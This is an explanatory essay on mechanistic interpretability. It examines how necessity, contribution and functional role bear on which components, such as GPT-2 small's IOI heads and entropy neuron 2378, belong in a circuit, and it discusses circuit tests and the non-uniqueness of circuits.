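The neuron raises the loss by 0.11 when the model is right and lowers it by 1.89 when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on about one prediction in 18, these effects average to zero, even though the neuron changes every prediction.

Stolfo and colleagues found this kind of hedging in neuron 2378 of GPT-2 small's last layer. On web text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was correct but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

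To test whether the effect passes through normalisation, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once normally and once with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing the factor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The rest of the effect must come from what the neurons write directly to the logits.

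The same study looked at what activates neuron 2378. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens and followed each with an exact copy of itself. GPT-2 small becomes very confident during the copy, because it only has to continue the repetition. When they kept the neuron from rising above its average level in the first passage, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to another 70%, which shows that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

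The neuron's input comes partly from the induction heads. Stolfo and colleagues disabled heads by making them attend only to the first token. Disabling head 5.1 substantially reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought the activation close to its level before the repetition began, although disabling either of these two alone made little difference.

### Is a role without an effect only a label?

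Each of the components above has a substantial effect when the measurement suits its role. The early IOI heads have large noising effects, head 10.7 matters most when the model is about to repeat a token, and neuron 2378 changes the entropy. The objection that a "role" is only a label if the component has no measurable effect therefore doesn't apply to them.

The objection is a good one when a component's role is inferred only from what it writes or what activates it. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output words were related to truth. Some of these directions had no effect on the model's true-or-false verdicts, and others pushed against the right verdict. The directions' weights correctly showed which words they affect, but not whether they help the model decide.

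The same is true of the weight evidence on head 10.7, since the head would pass those tests even if it never attended to a predicted token in real text. The better answer to the objection is that the head's role correctly predicted that its harm on IOI would shrink when the name movers stopped predicting "Mary".

The role of a rarely active component is harder to establish, because a missing effect can always be explained by saying that the right input hasn't come up yet. Researchers should specify in advance which inputs should activate the component, then test it on new examples of those inputs and on similar inputs that should leave it inactive. If it affects the output no more on the first group than on the second, the proposed role is probably wrong.

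A measurable effect can still be too small to support a proposed role. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, argue that entropy neurons stop models from copying false statements in the prompt. Their prompts follow the pattern "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, produce "France" from memory, or output something else.

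They set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activations and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of 12 neurons:

| Original answer | Switched to copying, entropy neurons ablated | Switched to copying, random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Something else | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The neurons changed more answers than about 99% of the random sets, so the effect is probably real in this model. The evidence is weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where the figures are about 91% and 92.5%. But almost all of Phi-1.5's answers from memory stayed the same, so these neurons can't be the main reason it resists copying.

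Counting changed answers is also a poor test of a neuron that works by rescaling, because shrinking all the logits together rarely changes which one is highest. The few answers that did change probably changed because of what the neurons write directly to the logits, or because of constants the model adds after normalisation. Tighidet and colleagues could better test whether entropy neurons restrain copying by measuring how much ablation raises the probability of the copied answer, including on prompts where the model's top answer stays the same.

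## What may one claim from each criterion, and which should decide membership?

Measurements of necessity, contribution and functional role each support a narrower claim than readers often take from them.

| Criterion | Strongest claim it supports | Claim often made instead | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | On these prompts, replacing the component with this value lowers the score by this much. | The component does the task. | A test of what the component does, and ablations on other tasks |
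| Contribution | By this measure, the component adds this much to the score in these runs. | The model needs the component. | An ablation of the component, alone and with likely substitutes |
| Functional role | The component does this job on inputs of this kind, and predictions based on the job came true. | This is how the model does the task. | A measurement of how much the job matters to the task |

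Four heads from GPT-2 small's IOI circuit show the difference. The figures are changes in the logit difference, with three-name sentences as the contrast.

| Head | A claim the evidence supports | A claim that goes too far | Why it goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, a name mover | It copies the name it attends to, and restoring it alone adds 2.575. | GPT-2 small needs head 9.9 for this task. | Replacing it alone costs only 0.294. |
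| 10.2, a backup | Replacing it costs 0.05 normally and 0.31 once the name movers are gone. | It takes over the name movers' job. | A larger effect doesn't show that it copies names in the same way. |
| 10.7, a negative name mover | It lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat. | It helps the model find the right name. | In the intact model, it pushes the right name down. |
| 3.0, a duplicate-token head | Replacing it costs 0.544. | It detects the repeated name. | Its attention fits this role, but Wang and colleagues did not check its weights. |

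### Matching the criterion to the purpose

A researcher who wants to know the effect of removing a set of components should measure necessity for exactly that set. Contributions predict this effect poorly because other heads can compensate for the loss, as they do when the name movers are removed.

Contribution is more useful for explaining a single output. If the model answered "Mary", the direct effects on that prompt show which components pushed it towards "Mary". Ablating a component shows whether the model would have answered "Mary" without it. The duplicate-token heads have no direct effect, so a full explanation also has to trace how their signal reaches the name movers.

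To predict what a component will do on new kinds of input, we need to know its functional role. If we know that some heads copy whichever listed item they attend to, we have reason to expect them to copy colour words in another task, which we couldn't infer from their ablation scores on IOI sentences.

### Three tests for a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit as a whole. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(X)$ the average logit difference when only the components in $X$ run normally and the other heads stay at their average values over three-name sentences.

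- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The circuit alone should do about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. The circuit and the model should still match after losing the same components.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large. Every component should matter in at least one state of the circuit.

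In the invented network, a circuit of S and A outputs 2, while the full network averages 1.98, so the circuit is faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing A drops the circuit's output to 0 while the full network still averages 1.48. B takes over in the full network, and adding it to the circuit reduces the largest gap between the two to 0.02. B also passes the minimality test because removing it lowers the output by 1.5 when A is missing, though it makes no difference when A is present.

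Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning that its components can together supply the output, so it is close to contribution. Completeness and minimality both concern necessity. None of the three assesses functional role, so a circuit with the right heads would get the same scores even if their functions were mislabeled.

The 26-head IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, retaining 87% of the performance. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1. Faithfulness was therefore no reason to include either group.

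Completeness distinguished the 26-head circuit from the simpler one when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, and the simpler one did not. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the 26-head circuit and the model, and similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and they could not explain most of them.

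Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a lenient standard, because a different $K$ could be chosen for each head. Even R would barely pass, since its average effect of 0.02 is 1% of the invented network's output.

### Testing circuits statistically

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues therefore developed statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Researchers had written two of these circuits into models by hand. Two were in GPT-2 small, for IOI and for "greater than", where the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The other two were in small transformers, for repeating earlier text (induction) and for naming the next variable in a Python docstring.

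Their three strictest tests were:

1. **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
2. **Independence.** This is the strict necessity test described earlier: the model's scores without the circuit should be unrelated to its normal scores.
3. **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing a useless edge would. To get useless edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from those.

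The handwritten circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed only independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit has the desired property, so a circuit can pass because the test wasn't sensitive enough to reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

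The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing edges from outside it, but not always more than removing a random set of edges of the same size from the whole model.

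Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, without making either circuit much less faithful. They removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had made the least difference when removed alone. The IOI result need not contradict Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that every head in that circuit matters, because a head can lose some of its edges and still matter. Wang and colleagues could also choose which other heads to remove before testing each one. A dormant backup head would pass that test, but its edges would be among the first that Shi and colleagues removed, because they make no difference while the name movers are working.

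### Why some searches miss AND and OR structures

Many methods build a circuit by testing one connection at a time, and what they find depends on the state they start from. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which several inputs can affect a component:

- **AND:** the component works only if every input is present.
- **OR:** one input is enough.
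- **ADDER:** each input adds its own share.

A noising search starts with every input present and removes them. Removing one input breaks an AND gate but leaves an OR gate working, so the search can miss the OR gate. A denoising search starts with every input missing and restores them. Restoring one is enough for an OR gate but not for an AND gate. Both searches can find ADDER gates.

Membership also depends on the search procedure. Suppose either of two inputs, $A_3$ and $A_4$, is enough to activate a gate. A greedy noising search removes $A_3$ and leaves it out because the output doesn't change. Removing $A_4$ now breaks the gate, so the search keeps it. If it had tested $A_4$ first, it would have kept $A_3$ instead. A method that estimates every effect from the intact model's gradients can score both inputs near zero and miss them.

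Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest running both kinds of search and comparing the results. Edges that only the noising search finds are AND edges, those that only the denoising search finds are OR edges, and those that both find are ADDER edges. In GPT-2 small on IOI, they then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much harm as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little harm, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more harm than removing one.

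The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more than the other, for example, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size.

They also prove that the smallest faithful circuit differs from the smallest complete one. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate. A circuit with both properties has to include every AND, OR and ADDER edge.

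Chen, Zhu and colleagues call a circuit complete if the model fails the task without it, which differs from Wang and colleagues' definition. One edge from an AND gate is enough to meet this condition, because removing it breaks the gate, but that edge can't make the gate work by itself. Such a circuit can therefore be complete without being faithful. Wang and colleagues' definition rules this out because it also requires the circuit to match the model when nothing is removed.

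### Does one behaviour have one circuit?

If either edge of an OR gate is sufficient, two searches can return different circuits that are equally faithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible circuits in a network small enough to check them all. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

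"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a network trained on XOR that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network deleted. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways that fitted their activations. Starting instead from two possible algorithms for XOR, the paper found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. So these tests did not identify a unique location for the computation or unique roles for its parts.

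The count of 85 includes circuits with unnecessary parts, because the only requirement was perfect accuracy. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. The median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so a large language model might have fewer than its size suggests.

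Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 small. They searched for sets of edges that can do the task with every other edge set to zero, which they call "sheaves". After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting sets for IOI had these properties:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
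| Accuracy with only these edges | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with these edges removed | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of all the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, although Chen, Jin and colleagues call the overlap close to chance.

They argue that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, but the removal results make this doubtful. Removing the first set leaves 1,193 edges of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance. If the two sets were independent mechanisms, the second should still work. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the model's other edges interfere with what remains of the second set.

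Across 20 searches with the penalty, the sets averaged 929 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in every set. That is still far more than chance would produce. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%.

The three edges lead from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 normally lowers the right answer's score. Zero ablation probably explains this by changing what the head does. Its queries and keys no longer receive information about the prompt, so it should attend equally to every position. It lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and "John" occurs twice, so "John" loses more than "Mary". If so, the three edges are nearly sufficient for the task, but the intact model does not perform it this way. One could check this by looking at the head's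 attention when only these edges are active.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowered it to about 31%, so the edges interact strongly in a way that removing one at a time did not reveal.

When they excluded all three edges from the search, they could not find an accurate set for IOI as a whole, but they could find one for each order of the names separately. Those sets may solve an easier task, because if the right answer is always the first name, or always the second, a circuit could succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

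How much circuits differ also depends on the method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* includes a test of ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one at a time. Changing the order in which ACDC tested the heads within a layer changed the circuit it found. With replacement values from a contrasting prompt, all the resulting circuits shared 174 edges, about half of the average circuit. With zero ablation, they shared 302 edges, but this was about a seventh of the average circuit.

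We should expect some non-uniqueness, because the output is roughly a sum of many contributions and different subsets can have nearly the same sum. If the right answer leads by a wide margin, small differences between these sums won't change the model's answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified transformer without normalisation.

It is therefore misleading to call the result of a search for a small sufficient set "the circuit". "A circuit that preserves accuracy under zero ablation" is more accurate. This problem is smaller for rankings by measured effect, because each head has one noising effect once we fix the prompts, the replacement value and the score.

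Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if a researcher only wants to predict or control the model, because several explanations could serve equally well. Uniqueness matters more for a claim about how the model works.

### Three views of membership

On one view, a circuit should include only components that are active in the intact model, because we want to explain the intact model's behaviour. Similarly, Billy's rock doesn't help explain how Suzy broke the bottle. This view gives a reason to leave out dormant backups, but it still needs a way to measure whether a component is active. The eight documented backups already contribute to the correct name's lead before anyone removes the name movers, so they aren't all dormant.

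Gong and colleagues defend a second view, that a circuit must include the backups because a causal explanation should remain correct when we intervene. They removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit running alone, then compared how far the logit difference fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. When they gave the circuit without backups the eight heads their method ranked highest, the gap shrank to 0.24. With eight random heads instead, the gap was 0.50.

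A smaller gap doesn't always mean the researcher has found the right backups. Heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced the gap to 0.18, but removing them was a worse match for removing the documented backups. The second view also has no obvious stopping point. Removing the backups may bring in other components, and only a circuit containing the whole model is certain to match the model after every removal.

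On a third view, only components with a stated role belong, because a list of parts doesn't explain anything until we know what they do. This fits the account of mechanistic explanation that Millière and Buckner apply to language models. It would exclude components that matter only because an ablation breaks the model. But it also makes membership depend on what researchers have discovered so far, so head 3.0 would not have counted until someone proposed a role for it, even though it was already affecting the answer.

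### Mutual manipulability

The two-way test that *The Neuroscience Lens* applies to circuits comes from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He calls it mutual manipulability. A neuroscientist might stimulate a brain region to see whether memory changes, then give someone a memory task to see whether the region's activity changes.

Craver treats success in both directions as enough to show that a part belongs, and failure in both as enough to show that it doesn't. This leaves open the cases where only one direction succeeds, such as massive activations. Zeroing them ruins the model's predictions, but their values hardly change from prompt to prompt.

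Redundancy makes the first half hard to apply, because changing one of two interchangeable parts may have no effect. Testing the pair together solves this problem, but an irrelevant part added to the pair would also pass. We would therefore have to show that each part adds something to the joint effect, as minimality requires.

A perfectly dormant backup is even harder to classify. In the intact model, changing its output might affect the answer, but removing it would not, and its activity might not change when the task does. Once the primary component is removed, the backup could pass both halves of the test. Its membership therefore depends on whether we want to explain the intact model or the model without the primary component.

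The second half is also less informative for a language model than it sounds. The easiest way to change the behaviour is to change the prompt, but that alters the activity of most heads, whether or not they belong to the mechanism. A researcher could compare a prompt change that removes the repeated name with one that only replaces "Mary" with "Alice". A duplicate-token head should respond much more consistently to the first.

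### What should decide membership?

Effects in the intact model seem the best basis for membership when the claim is about how that model does a task. Either a large contribution or a large loss in performance when a component is removed should be enough, because each measure misses components that the other finds. Researchers also need controls on other tasks to exclude general-purpose components. Effects that lower the score should count as well as those that raise it.

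Backups belong in a separate list, each with the component or components whose removal makes it matter. A researcher needs both lists to disable the behaviour, but may need only the main list to explain an ordinary answer.

A component's functional role should decide how much we claim to understand about it, not whether it is on the list. For IOI, the main list would include head 9.9 as a copier of names, head 10.7 as a suppressor of words the model is about to repeat, and head 3.0 as a probable detector of repeated names. Head 10.2 would go on the second list, under "name movers removed". A component with a large effect and no known role would stay on the main list, marked "role unknown".
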